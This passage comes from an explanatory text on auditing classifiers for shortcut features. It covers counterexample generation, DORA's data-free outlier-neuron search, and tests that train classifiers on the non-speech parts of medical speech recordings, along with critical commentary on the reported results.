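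A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two pictures. If a serious face now smiles, the classifier has responded to the facial expression, as it should. If the face is still serious and only the copyright tag has changed, the new picture is a counterexample. The method adds it to the training data with the correct label, "serious", retrains the classifier, and repeats the process. A teacher who knows what a smile looks like can identify the counterexample without already suspecting the tag.

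Bender and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, most of which Delzer and Bender also used in their study of SpRAy. The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder. The competing methods received correct labels showing which pictures contained the confounder, while the new method received none.

| Task | Confounder | Original classifier | Best competing method | Generated counterexamples |
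|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's equipment | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The teacher's judgement was essential. In a test on the squares, a teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random reduced the classifier to guessing, while a human teacher improved it. Most of the experiments, however, used an "oracle", a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who has such a network could use it instead of the faulty classifier. The results therefore show what the method can do with an excellent teacher, but provide much less evidence about human teachers on difficult tasks.

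The results also depend on the generator. With an older generator, the scores for the squares and the cancer pictures did not improve, and another generator lowered the cancer score to 48.4%. Bender and colleagues explain that weaker generators may favour changes that affect few pixels, fail to reach the new class, or produce too little variety. If an auditor sees no counterexamples, the classifier may therefore be sound, or the generator may be too poor to produce them.

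The method also worked when the confounder and the class always went together, so that the data contained no exceptions. Methods that give more weight to the exceptions cannot be used on such data. But the available inputs still contained the confounder. If every smiling face has a strong tag and every serious face a faint one, the generator still has many examples of both. A generator trained only on pictures without tags would be unlikely to draw one. A generator trained on a broader collection might, if that collection includes tags. The auditor is then assuming that the generator's training data cover whatever the classifier learned from.

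### Searching the network without data

The user can still examine the network itself. DORA, a method by Bykov and colleagues, looks for neurons that respond to something unlike what the other neurons in their layer respond to. It needs no dataset because it generates an image for each neuron. It starts with random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation, until the image shows what activates the neuron most.

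One neuron in CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet contains no pictures from the films. Because of this, when Bykov and colleagues compared the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most with a synthetic image, only the synthetic image revealed what the neuron detects. An auditor who had only ImageNet would have misinterpreted the neuron, just as a user without tagged pictures would misinterpret a tag detector.

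To find unusual neurons, DORA measures how strongly each neuron responds to the images made for the others. In the simplest version, it compares two neurons at a time. The average responses of both neurons to the first neuron's images form one vector, r, and their responses to the second neuron's images form another, s. The distance between the neurons depends on the angle between these vectors:

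distance = √((1 − cos(r, s)) / 2)

Suppose two neurons detect similar breeds of dog. Their responses might be (10, 8) to the first neuron's images and (8, 10) to the second's, which gives a distance of 0.11. If one detects dogs and the other a watermark, the responses might be (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives a distance of 0.71. A neuron far from most others in its layer is an outlier, and a person then looks at its images.

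Bykov and colleagues report that outlier neurons in popular image models often represented unwanted features such as watermarks, but that some represented unusual features relevant to the task. The auditor doesn't have to guess the confounder, but does have to assume that the layer under examination contains a neuron that responds mainly to it and differs from neighbouring neurons. The method can miss a confounder if the neurons that respond to it also respond to other things, and Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure doesn't account for this. It might also miss a confounder such as grass if many neurons respond to it and resemble the ones for legitimate outdoor objects.

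An unusual neuron is worth investigating, but it may not affect the classifier's decisions. Large pretrained models learn about many things that a particular classifier never uses, and a neuron for *Star Wars* is harmless if it has no effect on the diagnosis of pneumonia. The auditor can use the synthetic image to decide what to test. If it shows a watermark, the auditor can paste watermarks into clean pictures and measure how the classifier's output changes.

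### Testing input that should carry no signal

In some tasks, an auditor can remove every part of the input that should matter and check whether a classifier can still predict the label from what remains. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) applies this check to five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to develop tests for illnesses. It cites an earlier study of another collection, in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings alone.

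Jouaiti and Ma used speech-detection software to split each recording into speech and non-speech, then joined the non-speech parts. They trained one classifier on these parts, one on only the first second of each recording, and one on the full recordings, and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The first second usually contained no speech by the patient in TORGO, DAIC-WoZ and MDVR-KCL, but it contained detectable speech in 74% of UCLASS recordings and 90% of NeuroVoz recordings.

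The table gives the results for one of their three sets of sound features. The weighted F1 score has a maximum of 1. For each class, it combines the share of members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. It then averages the results, weighting each class by its size.

| Collection | Task | Full recording | First second | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
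| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to predict where each recording took place. It did this better from the non-speech parts than from the full recordings, which shows that background sound can identify a site. If one site recorded mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, a classifier could use background sound as a shortcut.

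Jouaiti and Ma conclude that cues other than speech may substantially influence performance in several of these collections, but the evidence varies more than that suggests. It looks strongest for TORGO, but TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. In DAIC-WoZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The scores from non-speech (0.74) and from the full recordings are therefore only slightly better than using no information. For MDVR-KCL, the non-speech parts were useless with these features, yet after noise reduction they scored 0.87 with other features. A test on about seven speakers can easily produce such swings.

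The auditor needs to know which part of the input should carry no signal, but not whether the cue is a microphone, a humming computer or the echo of a room. That part can be hard to identify, because pauses in speech may contain breathing or faint words that legitimately relate to an illness, and for a photograph the auditor would have to decide where the relevant object ends.

These experiments also trained new classifiers, so they show that a collection contains a shortcut, but not that an existing model uses it. They require labelled recordings that contain the confounder. A hospital that has bought a finished model can run the test if the developer used a public collection such as TORGO. If the training data are secret, the hospital could instead add background noise from several other sites to its own recordings and check whether the diagnoses change. This would be an insertion test,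 and the hospital would have to guess which sites to include.
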